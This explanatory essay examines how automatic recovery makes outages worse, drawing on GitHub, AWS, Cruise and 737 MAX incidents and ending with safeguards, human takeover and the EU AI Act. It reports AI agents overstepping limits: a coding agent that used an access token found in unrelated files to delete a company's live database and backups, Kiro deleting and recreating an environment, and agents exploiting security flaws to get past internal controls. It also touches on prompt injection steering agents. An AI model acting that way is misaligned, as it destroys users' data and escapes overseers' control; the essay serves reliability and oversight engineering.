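On 23 September 2026, planned maintenance on a main database failed at GitHub, a service that hosts software projects. Automatic recovery switched the work to another copy of the database, but several other copies in the region then couldn't stay up to date. With less database capacity, GitHub returned errors for three hours, and full service took 21 hours to return. These details come from GitHub's short account, quoted in full in *Quick thoughts on GitHub’s Sept 23 incident* (Hochstein, 2026).

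The failover led to the capacity shortage, but the main database was already having problems, so doing nothing might have been worse. Readers can rarely compare the two outcomes from an incident report, but they can see how the recovery went wrong, and recoveries go wrong in fairly few ways.

GitHub's recovery system was ordinary automation that followed fixed rules, like the systems in most of the well-documented cases. Three of the cases below involved AI: a Cruise robotaxi, Amazon's Kiro agent, and a coding agent that deleted a company's database.

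### Acting on a false reading

The Cruise collision of October 2023 is a well-documented case of an AI system's fallback doing harm. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which ran over her and stopped. The taxi then pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition, dragging the pedestrian underneath it.

Cruise (2024) published a root-cause analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses it to reconstruct the sequence of events.

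| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The taxi hits the pedestrian, and its software records a side collision |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | One wheel loses grip and spins |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds puts the taxi into a degraded mode, which makes it stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest, about 20 feet from where it first stopped |

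Exponent traced the movement to two errors. The software had an inaccurate position for the pedestrian, so it recorded a side collision and chose to stop in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software looked for another place to stop.

The software failed to recognise the pedestrian as a person, but better object recognition alone would not have prevented the dragging, because after the impact the software responded in the same way to anything that wasn't a vehicle. Exponent notes that an attentive driver would have known that something had been hit and would have investigated before driving on. Koopman argues that the taxi should have needed at least an override from Cruise's remote assistance staff before it moved. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the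 taxi was already pulling over. Waiting for them would have blocked a traffic lane for a little longer.

The wheel-speed check ended the manoeuvre without identifying what was wrong. Without it, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet. The check worked because it didn't depend on the mistaken record of a side collision.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a similar weakness in ordinary automation. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS was meant to improve the aircraft's handling, not to repair faults, but it also took corrective action based on a reading. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

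On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators found that MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down and that the pilots countered it more than 20 times. The false reading remained after each correction, so MCAS started again after a few seconds. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A second crash involving MCAS, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157. Boeing later changed the software to act only once for each high reading and to compare both sensors. A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, but it is enough reason not to act.

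A false reading can also prevent a fallback from starting. During the AWS outage of October 2025, the company's support website switched to another region as designed. AWS had also designed the website to bypass the subsystem that looks up customers' accounts if requests to it failed. But the subsystem returned invalid answers instead of failing, so the website didn't bypass it and blocked legitimate customers for almost three hours.

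### Automatic processes that conflict

The AWS outage started in ordinary automation that keeps DynamoDB, a database service, reachable. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. One component of the automation, the Planner, regularly writes a plan that lists which load balancers to use. Three copies of another, the Enactor, apply these plans independently so that updates can continue if one copy fails.

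Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October, two of the Enactors interfered with each other. They are called A and B here.

1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it. It then had unusually long delays and had to retry several updates.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. Enactor B took one of the newest plans and quickly applied it everywhere.
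4. B then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
5. At the same time, A reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced B's new plan with its own old one. A's check from step 1 was now out of date, so nothing prevented this.
6. B's clean-up deleted A's plan because it was so old. This removed every network address for DynamoDB in the region.

The automation couldn't repair the empty record because deleting the plan in use had left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan. Engineers identified the DNS problem after 50 minutes and had restored all the DNS information by 2:25 AM.

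Neither Enactor had broken down. A applied a plan that had passed its check, and B deleted a plan that was out of date. The fault was the delay between checking a plan and acting on it. If A had repeated the check as part of the write, it couldn't have replaced the newer plan. If the clean-up had refused to delete any plan in use, DynamoDB would have had an old list of load balancers instead of an empty one, and some of the load balancers on it would probably still have worked.

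Redundancy also made the conflict possible, because one Enactor could overwrite another's plan. Using a single Enactor would have prevented this, but its failure would have stopped all updates. AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault.

### Removing capacity that still works

Later that morning, the faulty health checks made AWS's load balancers repeatedly remove healthy servers. The changing results also put more load on the health-checking system, which slowed its checks. The delays triggered an automatic failover that took capacity in some availability zones out of service.

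Automatic recovery can overload a busy system by removing capacity. Suppose an application runs in three zones, each using 60% of its capacity. If a failover removes one zone, the other two run at 90%. If it removes two, the last zone receives 180% of the load it can handle, and the application fails even though all three zones were healthy before the failover.

AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM, engineers disabled the automatic failover, which brought all healthy capacity back into service and resolved the connection errors in this part of the outage.

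The outage had left AWS unable to start new servers reliably, so other AWS services couldn't replace the servers they removed. When the failed health checks shut down some of Lambda's internal servers, Lambda ran short of capacity and had to delay part of its work.

Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, took longer to recover. When a server's credentials expire, Redshift's automation replaces the server. During the outage, the replacements couldn't start, which left the affected databases in a "modifying" state that blocked all queries. AWS finished restoring them at 4:05 AM on 21 October, more than 25 hours after DynamoDB recovered. ByteDance's training system avoids this problem by keeping standby machines that have already passed their checks.

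### Recovery that keeps an overload going

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes metastable failures, which are overloads that continue after the trigger that started them is gone. A sustaining effect, often a recovery mechanism such as a retry, keeps the overload going.

Suppose a service can process 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 600. Callers wait one second for an answer and try each request up to three times. A short network fault leaves several thousand requests in a queue. The service works through them in order, so each answer arrives after its caller has stopped waiting. Every request now fails, so callers send each one three times and 1,800 arrive every second. The queue keeps growing even though the network is working again.

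Bronson and colleagues call a service vulnerable when it runs normally but can't recover from an overload once a large enough trigger has started one. A service can stay in this state for months without any sign of trouble. This service is vulnerable whenever it receives more than 333 new requests a second, because three attempts at each would exceed its capacity.

Retries multiply when several layers of software make them. Suppose a website calls an order service, which calls a payment service, which calls a failing database. If each of the three callers makes up to three attempts, one request to the website can cause up to 27 calls to the database.

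- The payment service calls the database 3 times for every request it receives.
- The order service sends 3 requests to the payment service, which makes 9 database calls.
- The website sends 3 requests to the order service, which makes 27 database calls.

When three layers each try a failing call three times, one customer click becomes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 database calls. If the database can handle 1,000 calls a second, it is vulnerable at any load above 37 clicks a second, compared with 333 if only one layer retries. Customers who reload the page add another layer of retries.

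This multiplication is easy to miss in testing. If each database call fails with probability *f*, independently of the others, the average number of calls per click is

(1 − f^27)/(1 − f)

With retries, each request makes an average of 1.11 calls when 10% of calls fail, 2 when half fail, 9.4 when 90% fail, and 27 when every call fails. In a test with occasional faults, retries would help customers and add little load, but this stops being true once the database is overloaded.

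The AWS outage included an overload of this kind, also in ordinary automation. In EC2, AWS's service for renting computing capacity, a management system must hold a lease on a physical server to start new virtual machines on it. The system needs DynamoDB to keep the leases active, so many expired while DynamoDB was down. When DynamoDB returned at 2:25 AM, the system tried to renew all the expired leases, but there were so many that the renewals timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

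AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 AM and restarted some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were active again at 5:28 AM, three hours after the original cause had ended. The network system then had its own backlog to clear, and EC2 didn't fully recover until 1:50 PM.

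Metastable failures are common in large outages. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues studied 22 of them at 11 organisations and found that retries were the most common reason the failures kept going. They also attributed at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade to this type of failure. Their study relied on incident reports that companies chose to publish, so it can't show how often smaller metastable failures happen.

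Adding servers can end an overload, but only if the scaling software measures the part that is overloaded. In August 2026, GitHub had an outage of almost eight hours after traffic reached a new peak. Hochstein (2026), in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series*, quotes the company's explanation that a helper program running beside a service had reached its limit. The scaling rule monitored the main service but not the helper, so it did not add capacity correctly, and the overload spread until four load balancers also reached their limits.

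### Remedies out of proportion to the fault

In December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used. The Financial Times reported that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour outage. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, a senior AWS employee described at least two outages in which engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

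Amazon rejects this account and attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access. It argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and denies that a second event affected AWS. Amazon says the interruption was brief, affected only a cost-tracking tool in one of 39 regions, and led to no customer enquiries. In a longer statement in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, it places the region in mainland China and adds that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems.

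The two accounts differ more on blame and scale than on what Kiro did. Amazon's reply doesn't address whether Kiro deleted the environment. If Kiro did, the broad permissions made the deletion possible, but Kiro still chose a drastic remedy. Neither account describes the original problem, so it is impossible to tell how disproportionate the remedy was.

A case from April 2026 is better documented, because both the customer and the hosting company have described it. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, kept its database with the hosting company Railway. On 24 April, a coding agent (Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in a test environment when its login details didn't match. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent searched unrelated files and found an access token with much broader permissions.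 It used the token to delete the live database and its backups with a single command.

The agent deleted the database while trying to recover from an obstacle in its own task, which did not involve repairing the database. Stopping to ask for the right login details would have caused little delay. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the deletion led to a 30-hour outage.

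The decision rule from the previous section shows how unsuitable this remedy was. Suppose waiting for the correct details would have cost $100, while losing the database would cost $1 million. To justify the deletion, the agent would have needed to be at least 99.99% sure it was right (1,000,000/1,000,100).

Railway's design also contributed. Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog that deletions made through its website could be undone for 48 hours, while those made through its programming interface took effect at once. The agent used the interface as an ordinary script would, so Railway's software had no basis for treating it differently. Railway later recovered all the customer's data. On 1 May, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that deletions through the interface can now also be undone for 48 hours.

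Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that officials tied some of the November 2026 outages, including those at the US National Security Agency and several banks, to rushed security patching rather than to automatic recovery.

### Repairs that hide a growing fault

A repair can also do harm by working so well that nobody looks for the cause. Retries, for example, can let a fault grow large before users notice it. If attempts fail independently with probability *f* and each request gets three attempts, only *f*³ of requests fail.

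| Attempts that fail | Requests that fail after three attempts | Average attempts per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001% | 1.01 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.11 |
| 30% | 2.7% | 1.39 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.75 |

The fault could go from affecting 1% of attempts to 10% while 99.9% of requests still succeeded. A monitor that counts only failed requests would give little warning. By the time users complain, retries are adding a lot of load, which can start the kind of overload described above.

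Restarts can hide a fault in the same way. The leaking payment service described earlier fills its memory in 67 minutes. If an automatic restart takes one minute, the service is up 98.5% of the time, which might not trigger an alarm. If traffic then grows tenfold, the memory fills in under seven minutes and the service is up only 87% of the time. The faulty release has been running the whole time, and engineers now have to find it during a busy period.

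Ordinary hardware automation can also make a failure worse. For example, a GPU on Lablup's cluster kept replacing defective rows of its memory without reporting an error code. Those repairs kept the GPU usable for longer, so operators should leave them on and count them.

People's repairs can also hide deeper faults, as when Anthropic's workaround for a fault in Claude hid an underlying compiler bug for eight months. An agent that applies workarounds automatically could build up many hidden faults, particularly if it closes each incident as soon as the symptoms disappear.

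### Recovery provoked on purpose

An attacker may be able to disrupt a system by triggering its automatic recovery, even when the recovery works as designed. For example, many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows the username can lock the user out by deliberately entering wrong ones.

Attackers can exploit any recovery action that outsiders can easily trigger. Suppose a cluster isolates each suspect server and tests it for an hour. An attacker who can produce one convincing false alarm a minute can keep about 60 healthy servers out of service without gaining access to any of them.

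Attackers can also target a fallback that has weaker protection than normal operation. For instance, a service might accept requests without a fraud check when the fraud checker is unavailable. This lets honest customers keep using the service during an ordinary fault, but it also gives criminals a reason to disable the checker. Engineers who judge a fallback only by how it handles accidental faults would miss this risk.

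AI agents add to the risk because attackers can hide instructions in the text that agents read. These instructions might lead an agent to post a wrong diagnosis or, if it has permission to change the system, to carry out a harmful repair.

### Should agents respond first?

In August 2026, people publicly disagreed about whether companies should give agents that authority. Tane (2026) argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that agents should respond first to every alarm and call an engineer only when they meet something new. Tane is building a product based on this idea.

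Tane's main argument is that companies set their alarms to ignore small changes so they don't wake engineers too often, but an agent could investigate thousands of these weak signals, such as a 3% increase in the slowest response times or a queue slightly longer than usual for that day of the week. This could reveal the growing faults that retries and restarts hide. Tane also points out that agents now write most code at many companies, so more changes can break something, while people still investigate each incident by hand.

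Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, responded the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. Hochstein treats an agent that looks after a service as a control system, like the automation in an aircraft. A controller has to be complex to handle many different situations, and an agent is complex enough that it could in principle do this job. But complex controllers are harder for people to understand, which becomes dangerous when a controller meets a situation it can't handle.

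Hochstein expects agents to fix many incidents. The danger is the rare incident in which an agent tries to repair the service, makes it worse and keeps trying. Engineers who then join have to understand both the original fault, which was already too hard for the agent, and everything the agent has changed. They may have to undo its repairs while it is making new ones.

Hochstein cites security incidents at OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face as evidence that agents behave in unexpected ways. Agents there used previously unknown software flaws to get past internal security and continue their work. Hochstein thinks more capable models might be even harder to predict, because their behaviour will become more complex but not necessarily more human.

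Tane wants most investigations to end in a proposed code change, with evidence, that an engineer accepts or rejects. This would prevent much of what Hochstein fears. But Tane's plan also lets agents fix some problems through automation without approval. Hochstein's objection still applies to those repairs, and how strong it is depends on whether an agent will recognise, before it changes anything, that it can't handle the incident.

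The evidence here favours Hochstein so far. The agents in SREGym often settled on the wrong cause, as Claude did in Palcuie's lost-cache incidents, and nothing prompts an agent to call an engineer when it is confident in a wrong diagnosis. These models predate the strongest ones of late 2026, which may be better at recognising their limits, but nobody has published a measurement of this in production.

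Companies that use agents this way have mostly started with work where mistakes do little harm. Somarouthu explains that Kiro's agent only investigates. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that responds first when the company's software builds and tests fail. In one case, about 44 tests on a new service had stopped running, and Claude traced the problem to a feature switched on that morning. A wrong answer there would mainly delay engineers.

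Tane similarly suggests starting by giving an agent read access, having it investigate the team's noisiest alarm for two weeks, and counting how often engineers reach a conclusion it missed. This is a sensible test for common alarms, but it gives almost no information about the rare incidents that worry Hochstein, because few or none will happen in two weeks.

Suppose agents resolve 95 of every 100 incidents 50 minutes sooner than people would, and make the other five worse. They save 4,750 minutes on the 95, so they increase total downtime only if the other five last almost 16 hours longer on average. Most failed repairs probably wouldn't add that much. But the blocked Redshift databases stayed down for more than 25 hours after the original fault was fixed, and the automation responsible was far simpler than an AI agent.

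## What limits keep automatic recovery from doing harm?

Suppose an agent managing the leaking payment service proposes limiting the service's cache to 1 gigabyte, which would stop its memory from filling up. But the service uses the cache to answer customers' questions about recent payments, so with a smaller cache it would have to query a database more often. Each of the service's 40 copies would send 60 queries a second instead of 20, raising the total from 800 to 2,400 a second. The database can handle only 2,000.

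The agent doesn't have this information, but several safeguards could still stop the repair before the database fails. They follow roughly the order that Zhao and colleagues recommend for changes to a running service.

### From permission to escalation

1. Permission: the agent's credentials let it change the payment service's settings but not delete data. This would prevent a deletion like the one at PocketOS. The cache limit is an allowed change, so it passes.
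2. Blast-radius estimate: software works out what the change could affect. Each copy has to restart to use the new limit, so changing all 40 at once would interrupt payments. The software blocks this, and the agent plans to change two copies first and then four at a time. But the estimate covers only the services that call the payment service, and misses the database that the payment service calls.
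3. Plan check: fixed rules or a simulation test the commands before they run. They would reject a setting that doesn't exist. The cache limit is valid, so it passes unless the simulation includes the database.
4. Trial: the agent changes two copies. A setting that crashed the service would fail here. The database load rises only to 880 queries a second, so everything seems to work.
5. Verification: after each group of copies, a separate program checks the service. If it also checks the database and stops at 80% of capacity, it halts the repair at 22 copies. If it checks only payments, the repair continues to 34 copies, and the database fails.
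6. Rollback: the agent restores the old setting. After two copies this is easy. After 34, the copies restart with empty caches, and the extra queries and customers' retries can keep the database overloaded. Customers who paid twice in the meantime also need refunds.
7. Escalation: an engineer takes over if the rollback doesn't work. The network agents that Malik describes also escalate when their confidence is low, when an incident looks unlike past ones, or when one of them doesn't respond in time. A confident but mistaken agent may trigger none of these.

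Adding checks helps less if they all rely on the same information. Suppose five checks each miss 20% of harmful repairs. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, of harmful repairs pass all five. But if 1% of harmful repairs depend on information that none of the checks have, such as the link to the database, at least 1% pass, about 30 times as many.

For critical decisions, Malik's system requires several separate runs of a model to agree. This should catch random errors, but probably not a misunderstanding that every run shares. The system therefore also tests every plan against fixed safety rules.

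### Caps, retry budgets and circuit breakers

Some limits can be enforced without knowing what a repair does. Malik's system limits how often agents can act and how many devices they can affect at once. Agents also have to lock a device before changing it, so two of them can't change it at the same time.

Suppose a service has 1,000 servers, each using 80% of its capacity, and a faulty health check wrongly marks 400 of them as broken. Without a cap on removals, recovery software removes all 400, and the other 600 receive 133% of the load they can handle. If the software can remove only 50, the remaining 950 run at 84%, and an engineer can find out why so many servers seem to have failed.

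The largest safe cap is

n = N − D/u

where *N* is the number of servers, *D* is the load, measured in fully busy servers, and *u* is the highest acceptable utilisation. With 1,000 servers, a load of 800 and a maximum of 85%, the software can remove 58 servers. If the load rises to 840, it can remove only 11, so a fixed cap of 50 would be too high at busy times. The cap also has to cover all recovery systems together. Four systems that could each remove 50 servers could leave the service with no spare capacity.

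A cap does harm when the alarms are right, because it can keep broken servers in service. If 100 servers are broken, a cap of 50 leaves the other 50 handling about 5% of requests. A rate limit alone only slows the damage from false alarms. At ten removals an hour, the faulty health check would still use up all the spare capacity, but it would take 20 hours, probably long enough for someone to notice.

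A retry budget limits retries to a share of normal traffic, for example 10%. In the earlier example with three layers of software, one click could cause 27 database calls. With a 10% budget in each layer, the average can't exceed 1.1³, or 1.33 calls per click. Even if every call failed, a database that handles 1,000 calls a second could then cope with about 750 clicks a second, compared with 37 without the budget. But during an outage, the budget prevents most failed requests from getting another attempt.

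A circuit breaker halts an action after repeated failure. Between two services, it stops requests for a while, then lets a few through and resumes normal traffic if they succeed. For repairs, it could block further attempts after three failures in a row and call an engineer. If a repair normally fails 10% of the time, the chance that any three attempts in a row fail is 0.1%. If something changes and the repair now fails 90% of the time, the breaker has a 73% chance of stopping it after the first three attempts. Such a breaker would have ended Lablup's chain of 30 failed restarts much sooner.

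The breaker counts only failures that verification detects. Each restart of the leaking payment service looks like a success, so the breaker would never stop the restarts. Recovery software should also limit how often it repeats a successful repair, as NVSentinel does for servers.

### Checking a plan against a model of the system

Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Adaptive Cloud Healing*, describe a more thorough plan check. Their system, PASE, works as follows:

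1. An LLM summarises the logs, measurements and alarms in a description of the fault.
2. It writes a recovery plan from a library of basic actions, such as restarting a service, adding servers or rerouting traffic.
3. A world model, which is a small neural network combined with fixed rules, predicts what each action will do to the system.
4. PASE gives the plan a score, which is lower if the model predicts a risk of exhausting resources or expects much of the fault to remain.
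5. If the score passes a threshold, PASE carries out the plan. Otherwise, it tries again or records the case for later analysis.

The researchers tested PASE on a dataset of faults injected into OpenStack, a widely used cloud platform. PASE's safety score was 0.89 with the check and 0.58 when plans ran unchecked. Average recovery took 72 seconds with the check and 77 without it, so checking didn't slow recovery. However, the paper's list of measures doesn't define the safety score, so the size of the improvement is hard to interpret.

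PASE cut recovery time by 15% compared with the closest alternative, which took 85 seconds, and by 37% compared with the slowest, which took 115 seconds. These results don't support the abstract's claim of a reduction of over 40%.

The check depends on the world model's accuracy. The model scored a workable plan above an unworkable one 92% of the time, compared with 76% for fixed rules alone. Errors can also build up over several steps. A model that predicts each step correctly 95% of the time gets all of a three-step plan right only 86% of the time. PASE's successful plans averaged 3.2 steps.

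The model learns from past faults, so it is probably least reliable on new ones. When Tan and colleagues introduced an unfamiliar fault, PASE at first recovered in only 40% of cases and needed about 15 rounds of practice to pass 80%. In a live service, those early failures would affect customers. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that PASE may still produce risky plans for extremely rare faults.

Operators can partly protect themselves by comparing the model's predictions with the trial's results. If a model of the payment service left out the cache's effect on the database, it would predict 800 queries a second after the first two copies changed, but the actual figure would be 880. The database could easily handle the extra load, but the 10% error would show that the model was missing something, and the agent could stop before changing the other 38 copies.

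### Five levels of authority

The agents in Malik's system gain and lose authority in five levels.

| Level | Name | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Advisory | Suggest actions for a person to carry out |
| 1 | Supervised | Act after a person approves |
| 2 | Monitored | Act alone, with a person reviewing the action afterwards |
| 3 | Autonomous | Act without a person on approved types of incident |
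| 4 | Self-improving | Also refine its own procedures based on results |

To move up a level, an agent must meet thresholds on five measures for a minimum period: its success rate, its average time to resolve an incident, how often it acts unnecessarily or incorrectly, how often its actions lead to a rollback, and how often people override it.

If an agent fails too often on one type of incident within a set time, a circuit breaker automatically lowers its authority for that type. If failures rise across all types, the whole system can return to only giving advice. Frequent human overrides also trigger a review.

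Malik doesn't give the thresholds or the minimum period, although they determine how cautious the system is. An operator who wants 95% confidence that an agent does harm in fewer than 1% of repairs would need to see 299 repairs in a row without harm. An agent would reach that number in six months for a failure that occurs 50 times a month, but would need more than 12 years for one that occurs twice a month.

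Level 4 is hard to reconcile with promotion based on past results, because an agent that changes its procedures is no longer quite the agent that produced those results. Zhao and colleagues argue that when the evidence, the tools or the conditions of use change materially, operators should withdraw write authority and return the agent to investigating until it passes new tests. By that standard, a level 4 agent should have to requalify after any significant change to its procedures.

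### Does success on common failures justify authority over rare ones?

An agent's good record on common failures is some evidence of how it will handle rare ones, because recovery from both involves some of the same steps. Hundreds of routine repairs can show that permissions hold, rollbacks work and the agent stops when a check fails. But they show little about whether the agent can diagnose a failure it has never seen. A good record therefore supports letting the agent investigate a rare failure or isolate a faulty machine, but not letting it choose a permanent repair.

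Restricting an agent to common failures is also hard, because the software has to recognise which type of failure has occurred. Suppose 50 of 1,000 incidents are rare and 30% of those look like common ones. The agent would then treat 15 rare incidents as routine and use authority it was given because it handled other failures well. Malik's system looks for incidents that differ statistically from known patterns, but this can't catch a rare fault with ordinary symptoms.

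Zhao and colleagues recommend testing agents on incidents whose true cause isn't among the listed possibilities. An agent should get credit for identifying what evidence is missing, choosing a safe next step, or passing the incident to a person, because a benchmark that rewards only correct diagnoses encourages agents to guess.

### Injecting faults on purpose

Operators can use fault injection to study rare failures without waiting for them. They deliberately cause a fault, such as disconnecting a server, and watch how the system responds. They can test the recovery system the same way, for example by stopping its controller halfway through a repair, sending it a false alarm, disconnecting its database or starting two conflicting repairs. These tests need to be limited to a small part of the system and quick to stop, because a test on a live service can cause a real outage.

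Standard test plans can leave out the recovery system altogether. In *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure*, Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied three generations of AI training hardware at a very large operator. The four researchers, three of whom work at Meta, mapped how faults spread between the hardware, its firmware (built-in software), the management software that diagnoses faults, and the orchestration software that schedules repairs.

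The oldest platform had produced 72,550 repair tickets in four years, and 49% of them involved more than one layer. Tickets involving all four layers took an average of 36.5 days to resolve, compared with 5.5 days for those involving only one. But the standard test plans covered only 20% to 25% of the mapped paths between components, and none tested the firmware or the repair software. More tests of the same kind didn't increase coverage, as a plan with 233 tests and one with 459 each covered seven paths.

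Kulkarni and colleagues' method chooses each new test by how often similar faults have occurred, how far they could spread and how many untested paths the test would cover. In simulation, it covered every mapped path with 9 to 12 tests per platform. Choosing tests at random from the same list typically took 14 tests instead of 12 on one platform and 11 instead of 9 on another. Most of the benefit therefore came from testing several layers together, and the order of the tests added a little.

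Full coverage in simulation means the plan includes every known path, but it doesn't show that recovery works. The researchers ran four of the tests on the newest hardware, and all four confirmed the predicted paths.

| Injected fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Network-card errors too infrequent for the firmware to report | The management software detected them from its own measurements |
| Circuit-board fault | Sensors disappeared, and nothing raised an alarm because the health check looked only at sensors that still gave readings |
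| Signals of a coolant leak and an overheating GPU | The system recommended two urgent repairs without considering a shared cause |
| Lowered temperature threshold | The monitor accepted a false critical alarm without checking the actual temperature |

A false temperature alarm like this one can mislead automatic repair. But none of the four tests reached the repair software, so they don't show whether it would have removed a healthy server. The simulated plans for the first two platforms included tests that began in the repair software, but the plan for the newest one didn't. A useful next test would let the false alarm reach the repair software on a spare server.

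### When people have to take over

Most of these safeguards end by calling a person, who may not be ready. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, explains why. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to operators, who then have to handle the hardest situations with the least practice.

Suppose eight engineers share 200 incidents a year, or 25 each. If agents resolve 90% of them, each engineer handles only the two or three a year that the agents couldn't solve. Bainbridge noted that skills fade without use, and that people learn a system mainly by working with it. The first people to supervise an automated system still have skills from operating it by hand, but their successors may never acquire them.

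An operator also needs to know what the system is doing when they take over. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An engineer woken by an alarm doesn't have that time. An agent should therefore escalate early, list everything it has changed, and make no further changes while the engineer catches up.

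Having people watch the automation continuously isn't a solution because, according to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people can't watch for rare events effectively for more than about half an hour. Alarms can monitor it instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarms fail. People also can't check a computer's decisions in real time if the computer uses more information than they can follow.

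Recent work suggests that the same problems apply to AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarises studies that link sustained AI use to weaker skills, less critical thinking and lower vigilance. Experts also rely on AI too much, especially when they work slightly outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) warns of the superficial approvals described earlier. These findings concern AI use in general, so they are only indirect evidence about engineers who take over from repair agents.

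Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on work or simulator practice, with training in general strategies because nobody can rehearse an unknown fault. Injected faults could give engineers this practice as well as test the agents. Randomly assigning some routine incidents to engineers, suggested earlier as a way to compare them with agents, would also maintain their skills. Both measures take time that automation was supposed to save. Bainbridge argued that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training.

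Practice can't help operators if a failure develops within seconds. Bainbridge concluded that a process that can fail this quickly needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build it if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

### Why a stop has to be an order

Recovery software can mistakenly restart an agent that a person needed to shut down. Suppose an engineer sees a repair agent deleting the wrong files and ends its process. A watchdog, a program that restarts processes when they stop unexpectedly, no longer receives the agent's heartbeat and starts it again. The agent then loads its latest checkpoint and continues deleting the files.

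The watchdog can't tell a crash from a deliberate stop by the missing heartbeat alone, so an engineer who stops an agent has to change its recorded intended state from "running" to "stopped". The watchdog should restart the agent only if its intended state is still "running", as it is after a crash. Kubernetes works this way. If an engineer ends one copy of a service, Kubernetes normally starts another, but if the engineer sets the intended number of copies to zero, the service stays off.

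A stop order has to meet several conditions to be reliable:

- Only authorised people can give or lift it. Otherwise, an attacker could use a false order to turn off recovery, or an agent could restart itself.
- It is outside the agent's checkpoints, because restoring an older checkpoint could erase it.
- It cancels any retries and actions that are still waiting.
- Every program that could start the agent checks for the order, including failover software and tools that undo changes. The check must be part of the restart itself, because an earlier one could be out of date, as it was when AWS's Enactor applied an old plan.

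Operators must also decide what the watchdog does if it can't read the order. For a payment service, restarting may be the better default because an outage is costly. An agent with write authority should probably stay off until a person confirms it may run.

Stopping immediately can cause damage too. If an agent is halfway through moving records between databases, some may be in neither place. The stop procedure should therefore finish or reverse the current step if that is safe, and block any new ones.

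### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has rules on human oversight and resilience for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Providers must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

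Article 14 doesn't mention restarts, so it doesn't expressly forbid a watchdog from restarting the system a minute after someone presses the stop button, though that would seem to defeat the purpose of the rule.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a fail-safe plan is optional. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs affect its later inputs, which is relevant to automatic retraining.

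Neither article applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the Annex III rules were originally due on 2 August 2026.

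The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made these changes, also affects which repair agents the rules cover. AI that performs only non-safety functions, such as automation or improving a service's efficiency, doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Articles 14 and 15 therefore probably don't cover an agent that repairs an online shop's payment service, but they may well cover one that repairs an electricity network's control software.
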